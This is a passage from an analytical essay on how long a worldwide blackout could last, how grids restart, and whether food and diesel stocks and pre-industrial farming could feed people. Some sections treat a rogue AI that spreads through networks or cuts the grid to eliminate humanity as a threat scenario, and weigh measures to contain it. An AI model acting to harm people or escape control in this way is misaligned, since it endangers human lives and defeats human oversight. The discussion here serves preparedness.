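Most reasons for expecting a short blackout assume that operators want to restore power, but in a severe attack they might not. Brooking expects responders to take extra systems offline as a precaution, and a government that believed a rogue AI was spreading through its networks might shut down many more.

Vermeer examines what the United States could do on its own, at short notice, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. One option is to set off electromagnetic pulses. He considers this highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances, because it would wreck infrastructure that people need and could start a nuclear war. Another is to shut down the internet, which would disrupt industrial controls, finance, public safety and traffic systems, and without preparation would seriously harm people's well-being.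 The shutdown probably wouldn't stop all internet traffic, because other countries control much of the network and it has many alternative routes, which also protect it from attackers.

A smaller option, which Vermeer mentions, is to cut power to a group of data centres or to a region. This would leave the equipment intact and could spare hospitals and waterworks if officials planned for it. But officials would first have to work out who or what was responsible, which emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, where participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A government that mistook a hostile state's attack for a rogue AI's might shut down its own networks needlessly.

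The length of a deliberate shutdown to stop a rogue AI would depend more on officials' confidence that the AI was gone than on repairs. Vermeer points out that cutting the internet would contain the AI without destroying it, so people would have to remove it by other means while their own networks were off. If copies might survive in backups or on isolated machines, officials could keep delaying the restart even if every power station still worked.

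## The view that everyone could be fed without industry

The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce think that everyone could still eat even if the power stayed off for years. They wrote the book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, and in 2017 Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) to develop its ideas, according to Westword's *This Organization Is Working on a Post-Apocalypse Food Plan*. Much of the group's work concerns disasters that darken the sky while factories keep running. Its case for surviving without factories comes mainly from a 2016 conference paper by Cole et al., which Denkenberger and Pearce co-wrote.

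Cole et al. assume a loss of industry close to the worst case, in which industry stops indefinitely and no electrical machine works in the immediate aftermath. They ask only whether the land could physically produce enough food, and leave economics and politics for future work.

### From pre-industrial yields to 115% of need

Cole et al. estimate yields without industry from pre-industrial yields. Rice yields in Japan in 1870 were about 40% below the world average in 2000, and wheat yields in the United States in 1860 were about 70% below it. From these two figures, and allowing for some improvement since 2000, they estimate a loss of 60%. Two crops in two countries are a weak basis for a world average, and they don't explain how they combined the two figures.

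The real loss could be smaller than 60%. Farmers now understand what fertiliser does, so they could compost human waste and return it to the fields, and they know ways to control pests without factory-made chemicals. Cole et al. cite studies in which organic farms yield from 25% less than conventional farms to slightly more. They don't expect farms without industry to do as well, because organic farmers still use tractors and bring in nutrients from elsewhere. Moersdorf and colleagues later used a crop model to estimate losses of 35% to 48% for the main staples.

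It could also be larger. Most of the people needed in the fields have never farmed by hand and are not used to physical work. Tools would take time to make, and land that depends on pumped water might grow very little. Cole et al. expect most of these problems to be short-lived and rely on stored food to feed people in the meantime. Their result therefore applies to hand farming once people have learned to do it, and the first harvests could be much worse.

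The next step is the amount of food the world grows now. Cole et al. start with 2.7 billion tonnes of grain a year, subtract 29% for moisture and fibre, and double the result because grain provides about half of all calories:

2.7 × 0.71 × 2 ≈ 3.8 billion tonnes of dry food a year

People need only about 1.5 billion tonnes of the world's harvest. Much of the rest is fed to animals, made into fuel or wasted, so harvests could fall a long way before anyone had to go hungry. The review *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, including Denkenberger and Pearce, 2025) reports that animal feed takes 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuels and other uses take another 9%. Chickens eat about 8 calories of feed for each calorie of food they provide, and cattle eat more than 30.

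Cole et al. assume that people would almost entirely stop using edible crops for feed and fuel. People would quickly kill most livestock that can't pull a plough and dry the meat over fires, while the remaining animals lived on grass and crop residues. Cole et al. also assume that losses after harvest, now about 35%, would fall by half as people harvested more carefully and threw less away. To keep the soil fertile, farmers would plant many more beans and other legumes, whose roots house bacteria that take nitrogen from the air. They would also spread human and animal waste, and ash from wood dug out of landfills. The ash is rich in potassium but low in phosphorus.

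With these changes, Cole et al. conclude, pre-industrial yields would meet 115% of human need. They give this figure in a single sentence without showing the working, and their published inputs do not quite produce it. A 60% loss leaves:

3.8 × 0.4 = 1.52 billion tonnes

That is about 101% of the 1.5 billion tonnes needed. Subtracting the remaining waste would leave only about 84%. The group's later work describes the 1.5 billion tonnes as a requirement "with low waste", so 101% is probably the better figure. The paper's world average for yields implies a slightly smaller loss of about 57%, which would give 110%. These differences are small for such a rough estimate, but they determine whether the world would have a little food to spare or too little.

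The margin is thin even if 115% is right. It would disappear if yields fell by 65% instead of 60%. If they fell by only 40%, the same method would give about 170% of need.

### Food by continent

Cole et al. also divide the food by continent. Their figures imply that a person needs about 2,100 kilocalories (kcal) a day.

| Continent | Current yields as a share of pre-industrial yields | Food per person without industry (kcal a day) | People moving out (millions) | People moving in (millions) |
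|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 240% | 5,500 | 0 | 400 |
| South America | 200% | 3,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Europe | 700% | 1,300 | 280 | 0 |
| Asia | 200% | 2,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Oceania | 240% | 7,400 | 0 | 40 |
| Africa | 130% | 1,800 | 160 | 0 |
| World | 230% | 2,400 | 440 | 440 |

Cole et al.'s estimate for North America contradicts part of the argument that most Americans would die. William Graham of the EMP Commission thought that a rural economy might support about 30 million people in the United States. According to Cole et al., North America could grow more than two and a half times the food its people need, even at pre-industrial yields. It would have enough land, but possibly too few people to farm it, according to the paper. If most Americans starved, it would be because they could not farm enough of the land in time or get the food to the cities.

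Europe's yields have risen about sevenfold since before industrialization, so returning to the old level would mean losing about 86% of the harvest. This is the largest estimated loss in the table, and it is based only on wheat. With 1,300 kcal per person a day, Europe could feed only about 62% of its people.

There would therefore be a famine despite the world average of 2,400 kcal a day, unless food or people could cross the oceans. A surplus in Canada can't feed a family in Italy if no ship can carry it. The same problem exists within each continent, because the table averages farming regions with large cities and exporting countries with importing ones. Also, each person would get the average only if food were shared equally. If half the world's people ate 2,900 kcal a day, the other half would have only 1,900.

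Asia is the weakest point in the plan, because its 2,200 kcal is barely enough and it has about 60% of the world's people. If every continent's harvest were 10% smaller than Cole et al. estimate, the world average would still be about 2,160 kcal, just above what people need. But Asia would fall below 2,000, and the number of people who had to move would roughly double, to about 850 million, based on 2016 populations.

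### Moving people by sail

Cole et al. would move 440 million people from Europe and Africa, nearly all of them to North America. They take their method from a 2016 paper by Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, which proposes refitting ships to run on wind power. They assume a typical voyage of 12,000 km. On the way back, the ships would carry grain to give people still waiting in Europe and Africa more time.

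The weight is manageable. If each traveller and their belongings weigh 120 kg, the journey would require:

0.44 billion people × 0.12 tonnes × 12,000 km ≈ 630 billion tonne-kilometres

World shipping carries about 53,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, according to the group's figures, and the group expects wind-powered ships to be about half as fast. At that speed, the migration would take only 2% or 3% of a year's capacity.

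The other difficulties are much greater. Cargo ships have almost no beds, toilets or drinking water for passengers, and the voyage could last about 40 days at half the speed of a modern ship. Workers would first have to fit the ships with sails or kites, even though no shipyards would be operating. North America's population would grow by about two-thirds while the people already there were learning to farm by hand. The paper doesn't discuss whether North American governments would let the ships land.

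Sending food might be easier. In a later paper, the group considered shipping 200 million tonnes of food a year over the same distance, which would feed roughly a billion people. This would require about 2,400 billion tonne-kilometres, a small part of the capacity they expect from a wind-powered fleet. To move the food inland, they suggest using cattle to pull cars with their engines removed. Cole et al. think people probably wouldn't have to move between continents if other sources of food were available.

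### Food from forests, straw, leaves and the sea

The claim that everyone could be fed "several times over" depends heavily on one of these other sources, which is cutting down the world's forests. Forests cover about 40 million square kilometres and farmland about 17.25 million. If forest land were as productive as farmland, clearing all of it would give:

115% × (1 + 40 ÷ 17.25) ≈ 380% of need

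Without heavy machinery, people would have to clear forest by cutting a ring of bark from around each tree, waiting for it to die and dry out, and then burning it. Cole et al. recommend this only as a last resort, and worry about smoke, spreading fires and the loss of species. This method would also be too slow to prevent hunger in the first months.

The later review counts only about 10 million square kilometres of forest as suitable for farming, and says a shortage of machinery would probably limit how fast people could clear it, even with industry still working. With that area, the same formula gives about 180% of need instead of 380%. Replacing tobacco, coffee, cotton and lawns with food crops would be easier than clearing forest. Cotton takes up about 2% of the world's cultivated area. Farmers could also switch to crops that produce more calories per hectare, such as potatoes.

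Cattle, sheep and goats can turn straw and maize stalks into milk and meat without eating anything that people could eat. But Holsteins, the most common dairy cows in many countries, usually eat a lot of grain, and García Martínez and colleagues are unsure how well they would do on straw for long. If they could cope, milk from grass-fed animals might provide about 8.5% of the world's calories.

People can also extract food from leaves with hand-powered equipment. They grind and press the leaves, then make the protein in the juice clump so that it separates from the liquid. The leftover fibre can feed cattle or rabbits, or be used to grow mushrooms. Some leaves are toxic, so people would need to know which plants to use.

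Wind-powered ships could still fish, although more slowly. Cole et al. mention fishing and crop residues in their summary but don't calculate how much food either would provide.

### The same problem under a darkened sky

The group did attempt those calculations for a worse disaster. *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled* (Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues, 2017) considers what would happen if smoke from a nuclear war blocked half of the sunlight while industry was also down. Most crops outside the tropics would die. Forests would also die in many places, and people would get some of their food from the dead trees.

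The world has about 90 billion tonnes of leaves and other plant matter that isn't wood. The calculation assumes that half is safe to eat, and that people can extract 5% of its weight as food:

90 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.25 billion tonnes

At 1.5 billion tonnes a year, this would last everyone a year and a half. Mushrooms grown on leaves, including those left over from the pressing, could provide another three years of food, and mushrooms grown on dead trees three more. To grow mushrooms on logs, people drill holes about 7 cm apart and fill them with spores mixed with sawdust. At a minute per hole, one person with a hand drill can feed only 1.4 people, so the plan calls for a billion people to drill. Cattle could then eat the softened wood and provide much more food than the mushrooms.

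In this scenario, fish could meet about 40% of human food needs for two and a half years if nearly every merchant ship were refitted for fishing. But part of that catch depends on the disaster cooling the ocean's surface, which would make nutrient-rich water rise and feed more fish. This would not happen with normal sunlight, so the 40% can't simply be added to the food available in an ordinary long blackout.

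Ultraviolet light would be too strong for most crops, so farming would restart with seeds from the Tibetan plateau, where crops already tolerate high levels of it. Only about 25,000 square kilometres are cultivated there, but if that area could expand 16-fold each year, the crops would cover the tropics in about three years.

Together these sources never provide less than 150% of human need over the ten years that Denkenberger and colleagues modelled. If the true total were a third lower than the estimate, there would be no surplus when supply was at its lowest. The researchers describe their calculations as accurate "to within an order of magnitude", so a figure could be ten times too high or too low. They argue that adding up several foods makes the total more reliable, but this helps less than it might because mushrooms, cattle and chickens all depend partly on the same supply of leaves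 and wood.

The case without smoke is much easier because crops would still grow. For this case, the 2017 paper mainly adds an estimate of how much food people could get from plants they don't normally eat. That food could be useful while they waited for a harvest.

### Pearce's plan for an attack by AI

In October 2026, Pearce applied these ideas to artificial intelligence in *Eight ways to feed ourselves if rogue AI destroys modern agriculture*. He argues that disrupting the grid for a long time would be a straightforward way for an AI to eliminate humanity. He says that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has been meeting utility executives about preventing such an attack. Pearce does not estimate how likely an attack is or how long the power would stay off.

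The Conversation published the original on 7 October, and the Danish outlet Økologisk Nu later ran a translation. Pearce's first priority is to shut down the AI and repair the grid. Until then, he recommends eight ways to get more food:

- stop feeding edible crops to livestock
- stop making biofuel
- ban the production of alcohol
- waste less food
- plant more legumes
- turn crop residues into food
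- fish from sailing ships
- grow food in gardens

Most of these come from Cole et al., though Pearce adds gardens and suggests growing soybeans in them for protein. Redirecting animal feed would help soonest because the grain already exists. García Martínez and colleagues calculate that the maize the United States turned into fuel in 2022 had enough calories for about 600 million people.

Pearce is less optimistic about farming than the 2016 paper. He expects yields to fall by 30% to 50% as soils lose nitrogen, and says that hand and animal labour could support only a fraction of today's population. These estimates presumably apply before people adopt his eight measures, since he later says that not everyone needs to starve. He also warns that damp grain would go mouldy without electric dryers, while Cole et al. expect people to dry food over fires.

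Cole et al. thought farmers might be able to keep using improved varieties indefinitely, but Pearce points out that farmers have to buy new hybrid seed each year, because plants grown from saved hybrid seed vary and yield less. This matters most for crops such as maize, which farmers in rich countries grow mainly from hybrids.

Pearce also expects Africa to fare better than North America, which seems to contradict the 2016 table. The difference comes from comparing the loss in harvests with the amount of food left. African harvests would fall less than North American ones, but North American harvests would start from a much higher level, so North America could still have more food per person. Whether people there fared better would depend on how fast they could reorganise their farms and transport.

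Pearce mentions last-resort foods such as bacteria grown on natural gas and food made from plastic. Some of these would be hard to make in the blackout he describes. Denkenberger and colleagues left gas-fed bacteria out of their 2017 plan because growing them would probably require industrial techniques. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, finds that such bacteria could feed the whole United States if every crop died, but only "as long as modern industry remains intact". Growing them would take about 6% of the country's electricity and $530 billion in new factories.

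### What would have to happen in practice

Cole et al. make a good case that the loss of industry would not by itself leave too little land to feed the world. Having enough land would not guarantee that everyone ate, however. Denkenberger said in an interview, *David Denkenberger on using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone*, that "we could actually feed everyone if we cooperate". He worries that countries which expect most people to die might steal food from their neighbours. If he is right, the pessimistic forecasts could help cause the famine they predict.

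There are good reasons to doubt that countries would readily cooperate. ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* warns that richer countries might hoard food while poorer ones could no longer afford it. Trade matters because surpluses are concentrated in a few countries. Argentina, for example, grows crops with enough calories for about 600 million people, 13 times its own population. García Martínez and colleagues cite a model of a severe nuclear winter in which a complete end to food trade leaves 32% to 85% of the world's people in famine, even with emergency foods. The model assumes a darker and colder world than a blackout would cause, so its figures aren't a forecast for this case, but they show that a global surplus does little for countries that can't import food.

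A blackout would also make it harder to cooperate. Governments would need to agree on shipments and pay for them while their phones, banks and ports were out of action. Farmers would need instructions on which crops to plant and how to manage without fertiliser. Cole et al. recognise that this information should reach people before the disaster, because most electronic communication might stop. ALLFED says there are currently no back-up plans for a major loss of food production.

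Several of the methods also need testing. For example, García Martínez and colleagues call for trials of how fast slaughterhouses could process more animals, and warn that a sudden large increase in slaughter would be difficult. This casts doubt on the 2016 assumption that people would quickly kill and dry most livestock. If they couldn't, they would have to choose between feeding the animals grain and letting the meat rot. *Resilient foods*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people know how to grow seaweed but don't yet grow it in many of the countries that might need it.

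Few researchers outside this group have checked its calculations. ALLFED reports that four of the ten most prolific authors on existential and global catastrophic risk are associated with it. Denkenberger also co-authored the later crop model, so the milder yield losses it predicts are not fully independent support for the 2016 paper. But the arithmetic is simple enough for anyone to check. The main conclusion depends on whether people could keep yields above roughly a third of today's level, stop feeding crops to animals, and move the food to where it was needed before people starved. The more unusual foods are not essential to it.

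## How long the electricity could stay off

The famine that pessimists predict would happen only if the electricity stayed off for months, while the optimists' plan is meant to work even if it never comes back. Most blackouts have ended within days because the equipment survived and engineers only had to restart it. Much longer blackouts have happened when equipment was broken or an enemy repeatedly damaged it.

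### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most large power stations can't start by themselves. Their pumps, fans and controls need electricity before the turbines produce any, and they normally take it from the grid. After a total collapse, engineers have to carry out a black start, in roughly this order:

1. They start a station that needs no outside supply. A hydroelectric dam needs only a battery or a small generator to open its gates and run its controls, and some gas turbines can start with a diesel engine.
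2. They connect this station to a dead transmission line, one short stretch at a time. A line that carries little current raises the voltage, as Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, and too high a voltage can shut everything down again.
3. They use the line to supply a larger power station, which runs its pumps and fans and then starts its own turbines.
4. They reconnect customers in blocks. Generation and demand have to match from second to second, so a block that is too large can slow the generators until they switch off. If the balance holds, the result is a power island, a small grid that works on its own.
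5. They adjust neighbouring islands until their voltages and frequencies match and their cycles are in step, and then join them.

The people restarting the grid are spread over hundreds of kilometres and have to act in the right order. A power station's crew must know that a line is clear before energising it, and the control room has to agree on each block of demand to reconnect with the company that supplies the area. Technicians have to drive to any substation that the control room can't operate remotely. The engines used to start power stations and the control rooms' backup generators burn diesel, and a gas-fired station needs pressure in its pipeline.

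Crews have little time to restore power before the batteries that run the switches, relays and radios at substations go flat. Utilities have often designed these batteries to last about eight hours, though some last for days. Mobile phone masts typically have between zero and several hours of backup power. Once a substation's batteries are flat, crews have to bring in a generator before they can operate it normally, and they may have no working phones to arrange this.

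### Great Britain's five-day standard

By law, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's grid, must be able by 31 December 2026 to restore 60% of electricity demand in each of seven regions within 24 hours after a shutdown, and all demand nationwide within five days. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft, describes how it plans to do this.

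NESO assumes that engineers will reconnect the first block of customers within two and a half hours of the emergency being confirmed, and another every ten minutes on average. It also assumes that 12 local restart plans can run at once. At that pace, one plan could reconnect this many more blocks in the rest of the first day:

21.5 hours × 6 blocks an hour = 129 blocks

NESO expects about one in 20 attempts to reconnect a block of demand to fail early in the restoration, and fewer as the generators take on more load. A failed attempt can shut down the whole power island, forcing engineers to start again. Cutting the failure rate to one in 100 would shorten the time to restore 60% of demand by 24%, according to NESO's model.

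The companies that would have to reconnect customers every ten minutes have told NESO they are confident they can. Power stations with 60 of the 72 gigawatts under agreement with NESO have confirmed that, by the deadline, they will be able to go 72 hours without outside power and then restart. NESO considers this enough to meet the standard.

But Great Britain has never had a total shutdown, so nobody has tested the whole plan in a real emergency. NESO rates the risk of its modelling assumptions going out of date at four out of five for both likelihood and impact, the highest combined score in its list. It is also concerned about keeping enough trained staff, and warns that mobile and landline phones may work only briefly. Demand is hard to predict too, because fridges and heaters that have been off for hours may all switch on together, while many businesses may stay closed.

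Under the standard, most of the country should have power again by the third day. The 72-hour limit matters most if the restart has not succeeded by then, because control systems and power stations would begin to run out of backup power, and each new attempt would be harder than the last. The planners aren't preparing for an outage of several weeks, and they assume no one is interfering with the restart.

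### Two grids that restarted within days

Spain and Portugal had to restart their mainland grids after both collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single cause but identified serious weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage.

Half an hour earlier the grid had begun to oscillate. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but this left many lines lightly loaded, and the voltage rose. Wind and solar plants then began to disconnect automatically to prevent damage. These plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection raised it further and caused others. Bialek notes that the grid collapsed within 90 seconds of the first disconnection, and that the automatic defence, which cuts off customers when generation runs short, raised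 the voltage further.

According to the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), a substation at Hernani, near the French border, had power from France by 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse. By 15:30 Spain also had eight black-start islands running, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Only about a fifth of demand was back by 19:37, the trade outlet Enlit reported, and 43% by 22:00, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025). Red Eléctrica had power at every transmission substation by 04:00 the next morning, and by 07:00, eighteen and a half hours after the collapse, it had restored 99.95% of demand.

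Portugal is a better guide to what a country could do alone. Its engineers began with two black-start power stations, a gas plant and a dam, and received help from Spain only later, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). The transmission grid was fully restored about 12 hours after the collapse. But Portugal's grid is small, supplying 5,900 megawatts before the collapse compared with Spain's 25,600, and nobody was attacking it.

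During the restart, some of the first black starts failed, and several lines switched off repeatedly. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the expert panel now wants mandatory black-start tests at least every three years.

The north-eastern United States and Canada took longer to recover from the blackout of August 2003. An alarm system at an Ohio utility failed, so its operators did not notice that power lines were sagging into overgrown trees and switching off. Other lines became overloaded, and the failure spread across the region. New York City had full power again after about 29 hours, but power took up to four days to return in parts of the United States, and Ontario was short of electricity for more than a week.

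In this case, too, engineers could draw on areas that still had power. Hydroelectric stations at Niagara and on the St Lawrence River had kept part of upstate New York running, and engineers used this area to restore much of New York and Ontario. Most of the eastern grid outside the affected area had also stayed on. Neither blackout shows how long a restart would take if every neighbouring grid were down, although Portugal's first few hours suggest that such a restart would be possible.

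### When equipment has to be replaced

A grid with destroyed transformers can't return to full strength until someone replaces them. American buyers now wait longer, on average, than the 12 to 24 months that Moersdorf and colleagues gave in 2023 for making a large transformer. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times* reports that average waits rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024. By the second quarter of 2025, they were 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 for the kind that connects a power station to the grid, according to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*. In May 2026, pv magazine USA reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

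Much of the wait for a new transformer is spent in a queue behind other orders. American demand for power transformers has more than doubled since 2019, partly because of new data centres. Patrick Tarver, a middleman who sells transformers, told POWER that he could deliver a standard substation unit 12 to 14 months after a customer approved the drawings. He has a commercial interest in making this claim, and POWER found it hard to confirm. If he is right, a government could probably get urgent replacements in about a year by moving them to the front of the queue. It could also take nearly finished units meant for other customers.

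This would work for dozens of transformers but probably not for thousands. Manufacturers build only about 1.3 large transformers per design on average (Pereira 2026, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*), so a unit made for one substation often won't fit another. The largest weigh about 400 tons, which makes them hard to move even when roads, railways and cranes are working.

Few utilities can rely on spare transformers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that a large transformer can cost up to $10 million, more than some utilities can afford for a machine that may never be used. American companies share some stockpiles, but the Climate Leadership Council's *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid* says these mainly serve large utilities and leave out most smaller ones.

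Transformer manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion since 2023 to building or expanding factories in North America. Siemens Energy plans to start production in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy expects its Virginia plant to be the country's largest by 2028. But these factories need electricity, and American manufacturers depend on foreign electrical steel and copper wire. After a regional disaster, factories elsewhere could run normally and ship transformers to the damaged area. After a worldwide loss, the factories and their suppliers would need power again before they could make replacements, so the waiting times above would not predict how long those replacements would take.

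Repairs can take most of a year even when transformers are not the main problem. Hurricane Maria knocked out Puerto Rico's entire grid in September 2017, mostly by bringing down lines, poles and towers. Just over half of customers had power again by the end of December, and about 95% by mid-April. The utility did not reconnect the last neighbourhoods until August 2018, almost 11 months after the storm. The grid was in poor condition beforehand, the utility was bankrupt, and the terrain is mountainous.

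Nearly everything needed for the repair came from outside. Mainland utilities sent crews, and the US Army Corps of Engineers brought in poles, cable and hundreds of generators. Even so, researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than expected died in roughly the first five months, or about one resident in 1,100. A household survey led by Harvard researchers gave a central estimate of 4,645 by the end of 2017, with a range of about 800 to 8,500. Both estimates are far above the official count at the time, which was 64, but they include deaths from the storm itself and cannot isolate the effect of the blackout.

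### When the attack continues

Ukraine is the best example of a country trying to run a grid that an enemy keeps damaging. Russia began missile and drone strikes on the power system in October 2022. On 23 November that year, one wave of strikes disconnected every nuclear plant from the grid and left most of the country without power. Engineers reconnected the plants within about a day, but the grid could then meet only about half of demand.

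Since then, attacks on Ukraine's grid have usually led to rationing, with each neighbourhood receiving power for some hours of the day. Strikes in the spring of 2024 knocked out about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of the country's peak demand the previous winter. In January 2026 an attack left about half of Kyiv's apartment blocks without heating, and the government declared an emergency in the energy sector. By then the attacks had continued for more than three years without permanently shutting down the national grid.

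Ukraine could not have done this so well alone. It connected its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022, and by the end of 2024 it could import up to 2.1 gigawatts. Other countries also sent generators, spare parts and used transformers. Ukraine's crews had years of practice, and its air defences stopped many of the missiles. Russia also had to make or buy a new weapon for every strike, whereas a software attacker that still had access could try again at almost no cost.

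The restart is an obvious target for an attacker. A power island has few generators and can collapse after a disturbance that would barely affect a full grid. Few stations can start one, so an attacker who had studied the restart plans would know which ones to disable.

A made-up example gives an idea of the danger. Suppose each attempt at a black start takes 12 hours and an attacker ruins three out of four. Within 72 hours there would be time for six attempts, and the chance that all of them failed would be:

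0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 18%

Engineers would therefore probably restart the grid before the backup power ran out, but they would fail in almost one case in five. The odds would be better if they found and removed the attacker after the first failure, and worse if the same flaw made every attempt fail. They could also disconnect the computers and restart the grid by hand, as Ukrainian technicians did after the cyberattacks of 2015 and 2016, though this would be slower on a highly automated grid.

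### Solar panels and small grids

People could get some electricity before the national grid was restored. Solar panels need no fuel and can last for decades. But most home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, to avoid electrocuting people repairing the lines. To keep working, they need a battery or an inverter (the device that turns a panel's output into mains electricity) designed to run without the grid. With suitable parts, an electrician could wire many panels to run pumps, radios or chargers directly.

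A 400-watt solar panel produces about 1.6 kilowatt-hours on a day with the equivalent of four hours of full sun, enough to run a household fridge or many phones, lights and radios. After Hurricane Maria, a community centre in the Puerto Rican mountain town of Adjuntas used its solar panels to supply neighbours with power, including for medical equipment.

Large machines are another matter. Running a 100-megawatt waterworks of the kind the EMP Commission described, day and night, would take:

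100 megawatts × 24 hours ÷ 0.0016 megawatt-hours per panel = 1.5 million panels

Running a big city's water supply on solar power would need very large batteries for the night, and perhaps several times as many panels in a northern winter. Solar power is therefore much better suited to village wells, clinics and communications. Diesel generators could supply some of the missing power until their fuel ran out, and wood-fuelled generators might take over in some places.

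Islanding, or running one part of a grid separately from the rest, could do more. A town with its own hydroelectric station might keep its mill, waterworks and cold store running while the surrounding region had no power. The operator would still have to balance supply and demand from second to second with few generators, and most local networks lack the controls to do this.

NESO is trying to make such islands part of its national plan, using small power stations on local networks. If these stations could reliably supply 500 megawatts in each region, restoring 60% of demand would take about 12% less time. One gigawatt would cut the time by about 21%. But only a few of Britain's local network companies will have such an island by the end of 2026, and NESO does not expect to expand them before 2028. Most small generators lack reliable communications and are not required to survive a shutdown.

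Local power also has some of the weaknesses of the grid it would replace. Small solar installations disconnected along with the large ones in Spain in 2025. Modern inverters run on software, and many connect to their manufacturers over the internet, so an attack could disable them in large numbers. Older or simpler equipment that works offline would be safer from such an attack.

### A range for each kind of loss

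The ranges below are based on these cases and on how long it takes to replace equipment. The regional ranges come from real outages, except for the longer waits for transformers, while the worldwide ranges are inferences.

| Kind of loss | Other regions still have power | Most of the world is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Software loss | Hours to about a week | Days to several weeks, or months where staff cannot run the grid by hand |
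| Physical damage | Weeks to a year, or up to four years to replace many large transformers | Partial supply within weeks or months, full supply after several years or more |
| Continuing attack | Rationed or intermittent supply for as long as the attack lasts | Weeks to years of intermittent supply, with some areas getting none |

The maximum length of an outage is hardest to judge for a worldwide loss of software. Countries with many hydroelectric dams and people who can operate them by hand could have some power within days, even without help. Others might fail to restart their grids before their batteries ran down, and would then have to wait for fuel, generators and skilled crews from countries that had recovered. This is roughly consistent with the weeks or months that Blouin and colleagues assumed recovery from a cyberattack on the US grid would take.

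Food supply depends more on how soon some power returns than on when the last home is reconnected. Fuel depots, waterworks, mills and grain stores use only a small part of a country's electricity. A grid restored to a tenth of its normal supply could keep many of them running if operators could direct power to them and keep other customers switched off.

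## Whether food and fuel stocks would last until a harvest

If electricity failed worldwide, restoring even a tenth of the normal supply might take weeks or months. Until then, people would live mostly on stored grain and whatever farmers could harvest with the diesel already in tanks.

### How much grain is in store

Estimates of the world's food reserves usually range from four to seven months. Cole et al. give a low estimate of 4.1 months, partly because they count grain at the time of year when stocks are smallest. They start with a minimum wheat reserve equal to about two months of normal use and assume the same for other grains. Normal use includes animal feed and fuel, so the grain would last about two and a half months if it were used only to feed people. Cole et al. round this up to three months and add a month for the food in homes, shops and warehouses.

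Cole et al.'s estimates by continent are 1.7 months for Africa, 3.4 for Asia, 5.0 for South America, 6.9 for Europe, 9.7 for North America and 13.2 for Oceania. They divided the world total in proportion to grain production rather than measuring each continent's stocks, so a region that exports its crop soon after harvest looks better supplied than it is. The African figure may be too low because cassava, a staple in much of the continent, keeps in the ground for a year or more and isn't included in a count of grain stores.

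Stocks are now larger than Cole et al. assumed. In late 2025 the UN Food and Agriculture Organization expected countries to end their 2025/26 seasons with about 920 million tonnes of grain, roughly 31% of a year's use. With Cole et al.'s allowance for moisture and fibre, and their figure of 1.5 billion tonnes for what people need in a year, that gives:

920 × 0.71 ÷ 1,500 × 12 ≈ 5.2 months

The world's population has grown by about a tenth since 2016, which cuts the result to 4.7 months. Adding the month of food in homes and shops brings it to nearly six months.

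However, the US Department of Agriculture estimates that about half of this grain is in China. China doesn't publish the size of its reserves, so the share is uncertain. If the estimate is right, China has about 14 months of grain for its own people, and the rest of the world has a little under three months on average. Cole et al.'s figure of 3.4 months for Asia would then be far too low for China and probably too high for many of its neighbours.

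Three months of food stocks could be enough if ships were running, because some part of the world is always close to a harvest. Farmers in India cut wheat in March and April, those in Europe and North America from about June to August, and those in Argentina and Australia around the end of the year. Without trade, each region would have to wait for its own harvest.

### Diesel for farms and everyone else

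Moersdorf and colleagues think farms could keep their machines running for the first year. They use an estimate that 147,000 kilotonnes of oil equivalent (ktoe) of diesel would be above ground when the power failed, in tanks and depots. Farming used 111,062 ktoe of oil products in 2018. If farms got all the diesel, it would last:

147,000 ÷ 111,062 × 12 ≈ 16 months

Farms would not get all the diesel, because heavy lorries, many trains and most large generators also burn it, and ships can use it. Half would cover eight months of normal farm work, and a quarter would cover four. Moersdorf and colleagues leave another 172,000 ktoe of petrol for essential transport, but petrol can't replace diesel in a heavy lorry.

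Governments would also have to start rationing quickly. The world normally burns about 28 million barrels of diesel and similar fuels a day, which would use up the whole stock in about five weeks. Two weeks of normal use would cut the farms' supply from 16 months to less than ten. In practice, the blackout would slow consumption by stopping the pumps at filling stations, but this would also keep fuel from farmers.

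Pumping fuel by hand is practical on a small scale. A rotary hand pump moves about 30 litres a minute, so it can fill a tractor's 300-litre tank in ten minutes, but a 30,000-litre road tanker would take almost 17 hours. Depots would therefore need small generators for their pumps, or tanks high enough to drain by gravity. Diesel also often keeps for only six months to a year unless it is clean and dry, so some of a 16-month supply might spoil before anyone could use it.

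Generators could use up the fuel stock fastest. They would burn about 650,000 litres a day to run one of the 100-megawatt waterworks that the EMP Commission described. One day's fuel would be enough for a year's field work on 6,500 hectares of grain, at a typical 100 litres per hectare.

### The same city in August and in May

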